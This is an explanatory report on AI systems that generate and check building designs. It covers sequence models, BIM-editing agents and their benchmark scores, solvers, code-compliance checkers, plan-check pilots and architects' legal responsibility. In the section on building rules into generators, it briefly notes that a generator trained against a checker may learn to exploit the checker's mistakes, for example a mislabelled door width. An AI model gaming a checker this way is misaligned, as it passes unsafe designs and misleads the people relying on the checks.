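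### Writing a building as a sequence

Language models generate text one piece, or token, at a time, and the same technique can produce a building. Given a brief or an outline, the model writes an object such as a wall, then its start, end, thickness and height, then the next object. Each token depends on all the earlier ones. According to *Computer-Aided Layout Generation for Building Design* (2025), this technique suits layouts because they are easy to express as ordered lists of numbers, but its main drawback is that generation becomes much slower as the list gets longer.

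Researchers have divided up the list in several ways. In *FloorPlan-DeepSeek (FPDS)* (2025), the model predicts one room at a time, so an architect could step in between rooms. *Unified Vector Floorplan Generation via Markup Representation* (2026) puts the outline, the graph of rooms and the finished plan into a single markup language. This lets one model start from an outline, a graph or both, whereas earlier diffusion methods typically handled only some of these tasks.

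The nearest equivalent for 3D objects comes from mechanical CAD. The model in *AutoBrep* (2025) generates solid shapes as a sequence of faces and edges, with special tokens that refer back to parts it has already generated. Two faces can therefore share one edge instead of having separate edges that nearly touch. A building model could use such tokens to attach a door to a specific wall, much as the structured text of Liu and colleagues lists each door under its wall. However, their model only reads existing plans, and none of these systems generates a complete building with its structure and services.

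File length is a serious problem when a model generates a complete building. The realistic house models in one recent benchmark average about 615 elements and 2,089 relations between them. If each element takes 10 tokens and each relation takes 3, the sequence has about 12,400 tokens. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would have about a four in a million chance of writing the whole file without an error. At 99.999%, the chance rises to 88%. Real errors are not independent, and many would be harmless, but one wrong coordinate in the stair core could spoil every later part that refers to it.

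The order of the sequence also affects editing. If the stair core and outside walls come first, the program can keep those tokens and have the model rewrite only what follows. But a model that continues from the moved wall will rewrite everything listed after it, including the toilets if they come later. The software could instead change only the number from 14 to 13, but it would then need another way to find the doors and neighbouring walls that depend on the moved wall.

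### Agents that write code for BIM software

A developer can also leave the geometry to existing BIM software and have a general-purpose language model write the code that operates it. Text2BIM, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early example. As *Sketch2BIM* describes it, several AI agents turn a written description into code, the code builds a model in the BIM program Vectorworks, and a rule checker sends mistakes back for correction. BIMgent, introduced in 2025, instead works through the program's buttons and menus, but it is fragile because it has to locate each button by its pixels on the screen.

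Newer systems mostly follow Text2BIM's pattern of planning, calling BIM functions and checking the result, according to *A Modular Reference Architecture for MCP-Servers Enabling Agentic BIM Interaction* (2026). MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to other software. *Agent2BIM* (2026) describes how such connections let agents build, render, measure and correct geometry.

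For the example office, an agent would look up the wall at 14 metres and the parts connected to it, then write a few lines of code to move the wall to 13 metres. The code would also lengthen the wall between the meeting rooms by a metre and move any doors. The stair core stays where it is because the code doesn't change it. This is an advantage over methods that regenerate the plan, provided the agent finds everything that has to move.

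Agents often fail to do so. *BIM-Edit* (Nithyanantham, Kujat and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 324 edits to 11 realistic building models and 36 small artificial scenes, all in the open IFC format. For each edit, an agent could run up to 20 pieces of Python code to inspect or change the file. Software then compared the result with a human expert's version and scored the geometry, the types and properties of the objects, and the relations between them, such as which wall holds a door. An edit counted as fully correct if it scored at least 98% on all three.

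| Model | Average score | Correct geometry | Correct relations | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 49.5 | 40.7% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.6 | 37.3% | 27.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.3 | 36.7% | 29.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43.9 | 27.2% | 20.7% | 1.2% |

Gemini 3.0 Flash put the right shape in the right place in about two edits out of five, but got everything right in only 5 of the 324. Qwen 3.6 Plus did best, with 11 completely right. The scoring accepted only one answer for each edit, though an architect might have been happy with another. That can't explain all of the failures, because even when the instructions named the exact element and gave every dimension, leaving little room for interpretation, the best model completed only 5.6% of the edits. The size of the building made little difference, probably because the agents searched the file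 with code and did not have to read all of it.

*BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller steps with 100 tasks, 20 in each of five categories. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 50.2%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 31.3%. These figures include partial credit, so Claude Opus 4.6 did not necessarily complete half of the tasks. It scored 81.1% when it had to create an object and 18.9% when it had to delete one. When an agent deletes a door, for example, it also has to remove the opening, or a hole stays in the wall.

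The two benchmarks come from overlapping teams, but creating an object was the hardest operation in *BIM-Edit* and the easiest in *BIBIMBAP*. This is probably because most of the objects in *BIBIMBAP* were simple and had their dimensions in the prompt, whereas *BIM-Edit* also required the correct properties and a full set of relations to nearby parts. In both benchmarks, the models struggled to keep the rest of the file consistent after a change.

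Some correct answers were also lucky. Kujat and colleagues asked which door in a building people would perceive as the entrance. GPT-5.4 searched the doors' data for a keyword identifying the entrance, found none and chose the first door on the list, which happened to be right.

LeCun says that almost no AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, Brown University (2026) reported. This matters less when an agent edits a BIM file, because it can move a wall, measure the result and easily undo the change. Claude Opus 4.6 used its tool most often in *BIBIMBAP*, about 4.9 times per task against 1.7 for GPT-5.4, and scored highest. But more attempts do not always help. In *BIM-Edit*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 16.5 rounds per edit and reached the limit of 20 in 46% of edits, yet finished third.

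A stricter file format could catch some of these mistakes earlier. *A Building as a Repository* (2026) proposes a typed intermediate representation, a structured description that sits between the agent and the BIM file. Types let software reject invalid combinations. For example, if the format requires every door to have a wall, an agent cannot save a door without one.

### Searching under explicit constraints

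The oldest way to automate a layout requires no training. A programmer specifies the rules every plan must satisfy, a goal, and what can change, such as the position of each wall. A solver then searches for the plan that best meets the goal while obeying all the rules. An exhaustive search can also establish that no plan satisfies the rules, which a diffusion model cannot do.

In the example office, the solver needs only one variable, the position of the inside wall. The stair core is fixed, so the program doesn't move it. Suppose the open office must keep at least 90 square metres, so the wall can't go below 13 metres. Suppose also that one of the long outside walls has a window from 12.5 to 13.7 metres, and that the inside wall is 10 centimetres thick. The inside wall must not end against the glass, so its centre has to be at 12.45 metres or less, or at 13.75 or more. The first option leaves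 only 84.5 square metres of open office. The nearest allowed position to the client's 13 metres is 13.75, and each meeting room grows by 1.25 square metres instead of 5.

The client may not like that answer, but they can see which rule caused it. They could accept a smaller open office or pay to move the window. A diffusion model or an agent with no rule about windows might have put the wall at 13, leaving the builder to discover the conflict with the window.

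It is hard to write down all the rules and to handle the number of combinations. Ten movable walls with 40 possible positions each give about 10 quadrillion plans. Solvers avoid trying them all by ruling out large groups at once, but this becomes harder when the rules interact, for example when a wall affects a duct, the duct affects a beam and the beam affects the ceiling. *FloorPlan-DeepSeek (FPDS)* describes rule-based methods as easy to control but too inflexible for complex designs. A plan can also satisfy every written rule and still be unpleasant, for example if a meeting room faces the toilets and no rule forbids it.

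Combining the methods makes sense because a learned model can quickly suggest a few sensible arrangements, and a solver can then adjust each one until it meets the exact dimensions. Raster-to-Vector already paired a neural network with a solver, but it did so to read floor plans, not design them. Dream emphasizes instant results, which suggests that it uses a learned model for at least the first draft. It also emphasizes precision, which suggests that something else corrects the draft. The company has not confirmed either guess.

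### Why only one wall should move

By the time the client asks for larger meeting rooms, other people have based their work on the plan. The structural engineer has placed columns, the MEP engineer has run ducts, and a supplier may have priced the windows. If a new version of the design shifts the stair core by 10 centimetres, they all have to check their work again, but they might not notice the shift on a drawing of the whole floor. One architect told Dawn Capital that if the software moves a window when someone asks for a different material, the result is "a broken file", not a variation.

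A building design generated as an image is almost impossible to control. A picture of an office is made of pixels and has no separate wall objects, so an image generator has to redraw the scene to move a wall. In doing so, it may make a window slightly wider or put a door on the other side. Even if everything looks right, a contractor can't tell the door's fire rating from the picture or work out how many square metres of plasterboard to order.

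A walkable 3D scene is better but is still not enough. Marble, a World Labs model, produces Gaussian splats, which are clouds of soft coloured blobs, and meshes, which are surfaces that simulation software can treat as solid. World Labs released a newer model, Atlas, in November 2026, according to its *Research & Insights* page. A visitor can explore a 3D scene, but an engineer also needs to select one wall, change its thickness and see what else that affects. Li also warns that AI-generated surfaces can look right but cut through each other or have the wrong scale.

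World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) compares structured 3D models with computer programs. A language model can sort a million numbers more reliably by writing a short sorting program than by writing out all the numbers in order, and anyone can inspect, correct and rerun the program. Similarly, an AI system can describe a building as a list of objects and let other software draw the views. The essay also points out that in a system that directly predicts the next image, kicking a ball and deleting a wall are the same kind of input. An architect wants deleting a wall to be a permanent edit that the software records.

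A potential customer could test this in Dream's product by exporting the office as an IFC file, asking for the wall to move, exporting it again and comparing the two files. The list of differences should contain the moved wall, the wall between the meeting rooms, any doors in the moved wall and their openings, and the areas of three rooms. The stair core should not appear. Dream has not said whether its models export IFC, or whether a designer can lock part of a building before asking for a change.

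### What general-purpose models can already do

Dream compares its models with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can generate images of buildings that may not be structurally sound. Elder told Dina that a hallucination, an AI output that looks plausible but is wrong, is a typo in a language model but a structural fault in a building. The criticism is fair for images, but less convincing as a distinction between Dream's models and language models, because a built world model can undersize a beam just as an agent that edits a BIM file can.

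The more relevant competitor is a general-purpose model with access to CAD or BIM software. Such models are already useful for drawings. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra rebuilt single CAD pages well but got about half of the values wrong when a design changed. A drafter could save a lot of time by having the model rebuild pages, but would have to check all of its work on design changes.

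The BIM results probably understate what the best models could do by late 2026, because both benchmarks tested models older than GPT-6 Astra. Scores in *BIBIMBAP* rose from 23.9% for GPT-4.1 to 31.3% for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well above both. The researchers also didn't give the models worked examples or a rule checker, both of which a company selling a design tool would presumably add. Mathur's statement that AI "really plays no role" in how architects and engineers draw may still be true of many offices, but the technology can do more than that suggests.

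Dream's best argument for its own models concerns the parts of a building that these tests leave out. *BIM-Edit* covers walls, slabs, rooms, doors, windows and columns, but not ducts, pipes or detailed structural systems, so it doesn't measure how well a general-purpose model could route a duct through the accountants' ceiling. A model that had learned from thousands of complete permit sets might well do this better. Dream could show this by giving its own model and a current general-purpose agent the same unfinished building, software and rule checker, and publishing both results.

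## How a generated design is checked against physics and the building code

Elder's remark to Dina that hallucinations are typos in text but structural faults in buildings understates the harm they can do in text. Dawn Capital points out that one invented citation in a legal document can destroy a client's trust. The remark also leaves out the steps between a design error and a structural fault. An error in a building design also begins as a wrong number or a missing line, and it hurts nobody until a contractor builds it. Before that, it has to get past the design software, the engineers, the plan check and the contractor's reading of the drawings, so the danger depends on which of these would catch it.

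Dream's claim that a contractor can build from its drawings doesn't settle whether the designs satisfy physics and the building code, because a precise drawing can still be wrong. If a drawing specifies a 4,000-millimetre beam for a 5,000-millimetre gap, the mistake is obvious when the steel arrives a metre short. A beam of the right length but the wrong strength would fit, so the builders might not notice the mistake.

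### One beam, two spans

One example is a simply supported floor beam, which rests on a support at each end. The supports are 5 metres apart, and the beam holds up a strip of light office floor 3 metres wide. The floor weighs 0.5 kilonewtons (kN) per square metre, and people and furniture add 2.4 kN per square metre, about the usual US allowance for offices. Each metre of the beam therefore carries 3 × (0.5 + 2.4) = 8.7 kN, roughly the weight of a small car.

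The load bends the beam most at the middle. Engineers express this as a bending moment, M, which depends on the load per metre, w, and the span, L:

M = wL²/8

With a span of 5 metres, M is 8.7 × 25 / 8 = 27.2 kNm. If an AI model misreads the span as 4 metres, it gets 8.7 × 16 / 8 = 17.4 kNm, which is 36% too little. The error in the deflection, the distance the beam sags at the middle, is larger:

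δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

E is the stiffness of the material, and I depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. Deflection is proportional to the fourth power of the span, so using 4 metres for a 5-metre span gives only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the true deflection.

Suppose the model picks a steel beam 160 millimetres deep, with a section modulus (a measure of bending strength) of 120 cubic centimetres. Dividing the moment by the section modulus gives the stress in the steel. This steel starts to yield, or bend permanently, at 275 newtons per square millimetre, and a safety factor of 1.67 lowers the permitted stress to 165. A common limit for floor deflection is the span divided by 240.

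| | As calculated, 4 m | As built, 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Bending moment | 17.4 kNm | 27.2 kNm |
| Stress (limit 165 N/mm²) | 145 N/mm² | 227 N/mm² |
| Deflection | 15 mm (limit 17 mm) | 37 mm (limit 21 mm) |

The beam that passed both tests on paper would fail them in the actual building. It probably wouldn't collapse on the first day, since 227 is still below 275, but the safety factor has shrunk from 1.67 to about 1.2. The tenants might notice nothing worse than a bouncy floor until someone puts a heavy load in the room, such as rows of filing cabinets.

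A conventional structural program, or solver, calculates the forces in a design from its loads, supports and dimensions, then compares them with the strength of each part. It would reject the 160-millimetre beam at its actual span of 5 metres, even if an AI model had chosen it because similar offices in a permit archive have one. But if someone enters the span as 4 metres, the beam will pass, because it would be safe at that length. Wrong loads can also let an unsafe design pass. If the model labels a storeroom as an office, the solver will use 2.4 kN per square metre, where even light storage calls for about 6.

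Catching a wrong input requires a second source of information. A program could measure the gap between the supports in the BIM model instead of using the number somebody typed. An engineer can also do a quick calculation. The strip of floor covers 5 × 3 = 15 square metres, so at 2.9 kN per square metre the two supports should carry 43.5 kN between them. The mistaken calculation gives 34.8 kN, which is 8.7 kN too low because it leaves out a metre of floor. This check works only if the floor area doesn't depend on the same wrong measurement. If an AI model had put the column in the wrong place on every sheet, the two totals would agree and the check would miss the error.

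The example also complicates Elder's statement, which Sunil quotes, that Dream's model understands how much weight the beams can support. That weight depends on more than the beam itself. In bending, the same piece of steel can carry 56% more per metre over 4 metres than over 5, and it can carry less if nothing stops it from twisting sideways. To calculate what a beam can support, the model or a solver needs the beam's size, its span and what holds it in place. Dream has not said whether its model does this calculation or passes it to a solver.

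### Getting a duct through a wall and past a beam

A beam can be strong enough and still obstruct a duct. Suppose the ceiling of an office is 2.70 metres above the floor, and the underside of the storey above is at 3.30 metres. A beam 300 millimetres deep hangs from that underside, so its lower edge is at 3.00 metres. A duct 250 millimetres deep and 400 millimetres wide, with 25 millimetres of insulation on every side, has to pass through a wall and then get past the beam.

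Routing software can treat this as a search for the cheapest path. It divides the space into small cells, blocks the cells that the beam occupies and gives every move a cost. Say that a metre of duct costs 1 point and a bend costs 3, because bends resist the air. A hole in a fire-rated wall costs 5, because the duct there needs a damper that shuts in a fire. The program might compare three routes:

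- High up, dipping under the beam and rising again: 8 metres, four bends and the fire-rated wall, or 25 points.
- Low enough to pass under the beam without a bend: 8 metres and the fire-rated wall, or 13 points.
- Around through the next room, crossing an ordinary wall: 14 metres and two bends, or 20 points.

The program chooses the low route, but the gap between the ceiling and the beam is 300 millimetres and the insulated duct is exactly that deep. The duct doesn't overlap anything, but it leaves no room for the brackets or for a beam that sags by 15 millimetres. If the engineer wants 25 millimetres free above and below, the duct itself can be only 200 millimetres deep, so it has to be 500 millimetres wide to keep the same cross-section. The hole in the wall also has to be wider. If a pipe already occupies that space, the program has to use the 20-point route instead.

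Clash detection comes afterwards and is simpler. The software puts a box around each part and compares the boxes along the building's length, width and height. If the duct is between 2.90 and 3.20 metres high and the beam between 3.00 and 3.30, they overlap vertically by 200 millimetres. They clash only if they also overlap in the other two directions. A model with 2,000 parts has nearly 2 million pairs, but the box test quickly discards most of them, and the software compares exact shapes only for the rest. To check clearances, it repeats the test with the boxes enlarged by the required gap.

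Someone still has to interpret the results. The software will report a clash wherever a duct crosses a wall, unless the model contains an opening of the right size. Once every pipe and cable tray has been added, a coordinator may have to review hundreds of reports, most of them harmless. The software can also miss real clashes, because it can't check a sprinkler pipe that nobody has modelled. Many permit drawings omit the heights of ducts. If an AI model guessed a duct's height, the duct may clear a beam in the file but hit it on site.

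Dawn Capital, which invests in this field, thinks AI offers the clearest return in this kind of technical design, because the work is repetitive, follows rules and takes hundreds of hours. That seems right for routing, where a program can try thousands of paths and measure each one. AI helps less with deciding whose design should change when two conflict.

### How small errors add up

Even a small building contains many beams, ducts, doors and dimensions. If a design involves 1,000 independent decisions and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and the average design has one mistake. For a 95% chance of a faultless design, the model would have to get each decision right 99.995% of the time, or make about one mistake in 20,000 decisions.

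If a separate check catches nine mistakes out of ten, only one decision in 10,000 is still wrong, and the chance of a faultless design rises from 37% to 90%. This assumes that the check is equally likely to catch any mistake, but it may miss a whole class of them, just as the solver cannot detect a wrong span.

Real mistakes also come in clusters, since one misread dimension can spoil forty beams. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on construction documents, describes agents that retrieve the wrong part of a drawing set and then compound the error in later steps. For a given average error rate, clustering means that more buildings have no mistakes, but those with mistakes have more of them.

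Dream's models may be less reliable for unusual buildings. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, study world models that generate realistic-looking futures in response to actions. Such models can stay visually convincing while drifting away from how the environment really behaves, and the researchers hypothesise that this happens mainly where the training data are thin. The result may not carry over to Dream's models, which produce buildings rather than moving scenes. If it does, a good average score would be weak evidence that a data centre design is sound when the training archive contained few data centres.

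False alarms add up as well. If a program runs 1,000 checks on a faultless design and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the engineer gets about ten. After dismissing enough of them, people tend to stop reading the warnings carefully.

### Turning a clause into a check

A beam can be checked using physics, but officials write building codes for people to read, so someone has to turn each clause into an exact rule before software can check it. The software then extracts the relevant measurement from the design, compares it with the limit and passes doubtful cases to a person.

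Exit doors are a good example. The International Building Code, the model code that most US states adopt, requires an exit doorway to have a clear width of at least 32 inches. It also requires enough doorway for the number of people inside, normally 0.2 inches per person. The code estimates that number from the area and use of the room, and a room for more than 49 people generally needs a second way out. Take a room of 1,400 square feet on the ground floor of the accountants' office, with one doorway that is 34 inches wide in the clear:

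| Use of the room | Area per person | People | Width for that many people | Ways out needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desks | 150 sq ft | 10 | 2 in, so the 32 in minimum applies | 1 | Pass |
| Seminars, with rows of loose chairs | 7 sq ft | 200 | 40 in | 2 | Fail |

The walls and the door are the same in both rows, so a program without information about the seminars couldn't detect the failure from measurements alone.

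*Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (Xiao, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar chain to explain why older checkers struggle. Those checkers compare one property with a constant, such as a door's width with 32 inches, so the user has to work out the number of people by hand and type it into the model, which defeats the purpose of automating the check. In the researchers' system, AI agents look up each step in the fire code and the BIM file and connect them in a graph, so a person can follow the reasoning. The system answered 84.3% of 679 expert-verified questions correctly, an improvement of 8.6% on a single agent with similar tools, but got about 107 wrong. With that error rate, an engineer could use it to find the relevant clauses but not to sign off the exits.

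Even the width of a door is awkward to measure. The table of doors in a drawing set usually gives the width of the door itself. The code's clear width, measured from the face of the open door to the stop on the other side of the frame, is often about 2 inches less. A program that compared a 33-inch door with the 32-inch minimum would therefore pass an opening of about 31 inches.

Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026), of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, work through the same difficulty in *ARCHER* with a parking space that must measure 2.4 by 4.8 metres. A BIM file may contain the space as a solid, as painted lines or as an object with a typed width and length. The typed numbers may be out of date, and a rectangle drawn around a skewed space gives the wrong size. None of the four measuring methods the researchers compare can handle a column that sticks out into the space.

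Their answer is to separate the meaning of a rule from the measuring. An expert on the code writes the rule as a flow chart and labels the parts of an example building. AI agents then write a checking program in Python, run it on the example and revise it for up to 30 rounds until it agrees with the expert. For each parking space, the finished program returns one of five verdicts:

- PASS means that the space is big enough.
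- FAIL means that it is too small and the designer has to change it.
- ALERT means that the file is incomplete or mislabelled, so someone has to repair it before the check can run.
- MANUAL_CHECK means that a person has to decide. A "parking space" 10 metres long gets this verdict because it is probably something else.
- NA means that the rule doesn't apply, as with parking spaces on the upper storeys in this example.

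Anand and colleagues tried ten rules on a second set of building models with 270 labelled parts. The checkers that GPT-5.5 wrote agreed with the experts on 97.6% of the parts, and model fees averaged $4.59 per rule. Average agreement across four AI models was 85%, compared with 47% when a single agent wrote the checker from the rule alone. The scoring penalises parts that a checker overlooks, so one that judges three spaces correctly but never finds the fourth scores 75%. This is sensible because an exit door that the software doesn't find will never appear on a list of failures.

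The 97.6% is probably a little high, since the researchers scored the best version of each checker, and a building department wouldn't know in advance which version that was. The cost of $4.59 per rule also excludes the experts' time. Model fees for 1,000 rules would be less than $5,000, far less than the cost of having specialists write 1,000 flow charts and label the examples. The programs also check each rule separately, so they would not detect that widening a door to satisfy one clause breaks another.

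### Tests on construction drawings

These checkers start from BIM files. Given a PDF of a permit set instead, the software first has to find each door. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten AI models could count the doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets on 120 floor plans. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall. It counted bedrooms correctly on 89% of the plans and toilets on 82%, but doors on only 39% and windows on 34%.

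This is probably because bedrooms and toilets often have a written label, whereas a door is drawn as an arc and a gap in a wall. The researchers also asked 192 questions about 21 drawings, and the best models scored up to 95% on questions that only required reading text. Exact counting is a strict test, since a model that finds 19 of 20 doors gets no credit, and Gemini 3 Pro's door counts were off by 15% on average. But one missing door can change the result of an exit check. Kondratenko and colleagues advise against relying on such models alone to check fire exits or the distance to them.

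*AEC-Bench* tests agents on tasks closer to a reviewer's daily work. Mankodiya and colleagues collected documents from public building projects, and experts planted realistic errors in them, such as a reference to a detail that doesn't exist. The researchers then gave 196 tasks to agents based on two OpenAI and two Anthropic models, which could search the files, write code and turn pages into images. Each agent tried each task once with extra document-reading tools and once without them, and could earn partial credit. The tools belong to the AI company Nomic, as do three of the researchers' four listed addresses.

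| Task | Best score, standard tools | Best score, with Nomic's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Find references that lead nowhere | 84.3 | 77.5 |
| Find the right sheet and detail | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Answer a technical question about a detail | 60.7 | 85.7 |
| Find conflicts between drawings and specification | 55.0 | 71.8 |
| Check that a label describes the part it points to | 42.9 | 35.7 |
| Check a contractor's submittal against the design | 17.1 | 23.1 |

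Labels are the clearest example. In two of the 14 tasks, the agents could spot the error from the words alone, and they scored close to 100%. In ten others, they had to follow a line from the label to the part it pointed at, and they scored 5%. They had looked at images of the pages, so they failed at interpreting them. One such error would be a "supply duct" label that points to a drainpipe, and a contractor who trusts the label will repeat the mistake in the building.

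The agents' low scores on submittals, the product data and workshop drawings that a contractor sends for approval, came instead from reporting many problems that weren't there. The marking may also have contributed, since professionals differ on which discrepancies are worth raising.

All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the best scores by late 2026 were probably higher. But Astra had trouble revising engineering drawings, which suggests that the harder problems remained. Dream could avoid some of them by checking its design in whatever structured form its models generate, before converting it to a PDF. It would then also need to check that the printed sheets match the design, because the contractor builds from those sheets.

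### Plan check in Los Angeles and Seattle

Some building departments already use AI on real permit applications. After the fires of January 2025 destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles, LA County (2025) launched a pilot called eCheck with Archistar, a Sydney company. The pilot at first checked only zoning rules, and only for single-family homes that owners were rebuilding in two communities. An owner uploads the drawings as a PDF, answers some questions and gets a clause-by-clause report to attach to the permit application.

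By early 2026 the software also covered parts of the building code. LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026), a presentation for residents, lists items the software can check, including room sizes, stairways, smoke alarms and ventilation. It checks glazing, for instance, by comparing the rooms on the plan with the windows on the elevations. The county says the software can't yet check structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans, so a human examiner would still have to catch an undersized beam or a badly placed duct. Dream says these parts of a building are what set its models apart.

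People do much of the work behind eCheck. A county planner reviews the report, and according to LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), an earlier version of the presentation, city staff help verify the software. Gordon (2025), writing on Archistar's website, says the company's own Los Angeles team reviews every plan. Archistar warned early users that results might take up to 10 business days. The company told residents that pre-checking could cut a year-long permit process to a month or two, or even make approval instant. That may be possible for a simple house on a known plot, but the human review makes it hard to tell how accurate the AI is alone.

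Between March and October 2025, Seattle city staff reviewed a set of real permit applications that the company CivCheck also ran through its software (City of Seattle, 2026). The software was 87% accurate on whether an application was complete and 92% accurate on whether the design complied with the code. According to the city's evaluation report, CivCheck applies fixed rules to data taken from the application, so the AI doesn't make up the rule each time. CivCheck's employees entered the applications and improved the software's accuracy by adjusting it during the trial, so an ordinary applicant in another city might get worse results at first.

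An accuracy of 92% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many violations there were. If 50 out of 1,000 checks involved a real violation, a program that passed everything would be 95% accurate and would miss all 50. For safety, the useful numbers are the share of violations the software finds and the share of its warnings that are false. A city's own reviewers also miss violations, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure.

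AI review can be useful well before it is perfect, because human applicants make so many mistakes. The City of Seattle's *Modernizing Seattle's Permitting Process* reports that 50–70% of applications arrived incomplete or incorrect. Software that spots a missing sheet on the day of submission saves a round of letters. The figure is also a fair standard for Dream, whose permit sets can contain some errors and still be better than usual. However, it doesn't distinguish paperwork errors, such as a missing form, from dangerous ones, such as an undersized beam.

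These programmes are adding commercial buildings more slowly than houses. Honolulu's permitting department, for example, introduced CivCheck for homes and planned to add commercial projects by mid-2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits*.

### Checking afterwards or building the rules in

All of these checks happen after the design is finished. Rais of Davis AI prefers to build the rules into the generation process instead. The choice depends partly on how often the generator makes errors.

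*Where Generated Floor Plans Stop* (Shao, 2026) tested the shapes of rooms in generated floor plans. Shao, who works at the architecture firm SOM, set a minimum ratio of short side to long side for each type of room, so that the check rejected 5% of the real apartments in the RPLAN dataset. The same check rejected 33.7% of the plans from House-GAN++, a 2021 generator that draws each room as a small image. The score researchers normally use compares the requested connections between rooms with those in the plan. It barely predicted which plans would pass, since a plan can have the right connections and still have rooms that are too narrow.

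If two-thirds of plans pass a check, a program needs only one or two drafts to get an acceptable one. But if there were 20 independent rules and 66.3% of drafts passed each, it would need about 3,700 drafts on average to find one that passed them all. If 95% passed each rule, it would need about three. Filtering therefore works well if the generator is already good. Otherwise, at least some of the rules have to be built into it.

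Building a rule into the generator is riskier when the rule is only a convention. Shao's check also rejected a real Swiss apartment because its kitchen measured 1.30 by 4.57 metres, a ratio of 0.285 where the minimum was 0.304. The US model codes that Shao consulted set no limit on this ratio. If the rule is checked after generation, an architect can still see the kitchen and may decide to keep it. If the rule is built into the generator, the architect never sees that option.

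It is easy to set the limits too strictly. Shao found that a threshold that rejected the worst 5% of rooms would reject about 30% of real plans, because a single bad room fails the whole plan. A plan with seven rooms would fail at that rate if the rooms failed independently (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%). A company that tuned each rule on single rooms or beams could end up with a generator that avoided a large share of good buildings.

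Using the same checker to train a generator and to check its designs is also risky, because the generator may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. For example, if the checker reads a door's typed width instead of measuring the opening, a file that labels a 31-inch opening "32 inches" will pass. If the generator and the checker both take the beam's span from the same misread dimension, both will accept the wrong span of 4 metres.

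It makes sense to build into the model the few rules that are exact and never change during a project, such as a minimum corridor width or the position of the stair core. A separate program can then check beam strength, clashes and exits, using measurements from the finished drawings. If a beam spans 5 metres, that figure should come from the survey or the architect's plan, and an engineer should check it against the calculation before anyone orders the steel.

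## Who is legally responsible for an AI-generated design

An engineer who approves a beam calculation normally also signs the drawing of the beam, and under US law that signature makes the engineer responsible for the design. Dream says it has taken on this kind of responsibility. According to Dina, it has been the architect of record on ten projects in California and Texas and has completed one of them, a family home in Austin, from start to finish. The company also says it has supported $20 million of property development in total.

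Sunil gives the same number of projects in the same two states, but describes them as "active" projects on which Dream's platform is "already deployed". A shop that an architecture firm sketched with the software would fit that description, and the firm, not Dream, would be legally responsible for the drawings. Both accounts can be true if Dream uses its own platform on projects where it is the architect of record, though a finished house would not normally be called an active project.

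If the $20 million covers all ten projects, they average $2 million each, a little less than the $2.4 million accountants' office. "Supported" is vague, and the sum may include land, or projects where Dream only helped with an early estimate. Either way, the total is probably too small to include a data centre, since even a small 2-megawatt site would cost about $20 million at a rough $10 million per megawatt of computing capacity.

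Public records could settle which account is right. Texas requires every business that offers architectural services to register with the state board each year, under Justia's *22 TX Admin Code § 1.124*, and anyone can look up a firm in the Texas Board of Architectural Examiners' *Business Search*. The first name to search is Dream Technologies Inc, the employer in the job advertisement *Founding Lead Engineer* and probably the same company as Dream. California architects have to tell their board which company they work through. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (TDLR) publishes records of commercial projects that include the designer's name. One TDLR record, for a 4,246-square-foot podcast studio, lists the owner, the tenant and the design firm.

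The permit numbers of the ten projects would be an even quicker way to find out who took responsibility for the drawings, because the approved copies should carry that person's stamp. Neither Dina nor Sunil gives a permit number, a registration number or the name of Dream's architect.

### What an architect of record does

The architect of record for the accountants' office would start by agreeing a contract with the client, and one of its most important terms is who coordinates the engineers. The California Architects Board's *Building Official Information Guide* (2021) covers the case of an owner who hires the architect and each engineer separately, then needs a change that affects all of their drawings. The building department can't make the architect sign for the engineers' work, and the owner has to arrange the coordination. An architect can take it on, but only by accepting responsibility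 for it. Without a term assigning coordination, there might be no single designer responsible for the 2 inches missing above the accountants' ceiling. Dream's main selling point is that its models fit the parts of a building together, so a client would want that promise in the contract too.

The architect then directs the staff and consultants who produce the drawings, and stamps and signs the result. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 5536.1*, the stamp is evidence of the architect's responsibility for the documents, and leaving it off is a misdemeanour. California architects usually stamp every sheet and the cover of the specification. They can submit unstamped drawings for plan check if they include a signed statement that they hold a licence, but they have to stamp the set after making the examiners' corrections and before the department issues the permit. If an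 examiner redraws an exit without the architect's approval, the architect isn't responsible for any damage the change causes.

During construction, the architect may answer the contractor's questions and visit the site. California defines this observation as periodic checks that completed work generally follows the plans. It doesn't include directing the builders or keeping the site safe. Architects don't have to provide these services unless they have agreed to, and a building department can't require them to review the contractor's workshop drawings. So we can't tell from the term "architect of record" whether Dream stayed involved after the permits were issued.

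### Who can seal a drawing that software made

Elder and Mathur can own a design company, but a licensed architect has to control its architectural work, because an architect's licence belongs to a person. California lets architects go into business with non-architects on that condition, according to Legalfina's *Section § 5535*. In Texas, *22 Tex. Admin. Code § 1.123* requires architects to supervise everything that a firm's unregistered staff do for clients, and other businesses may not use any form of the word "architect" to describe their services there. If Dream also wanted to offer engineering in Texas, it would need a second registration with the engineers' board, and Public.Law's *Tex. Occ. Code Section 1001.405* allows only engineers to do that work.

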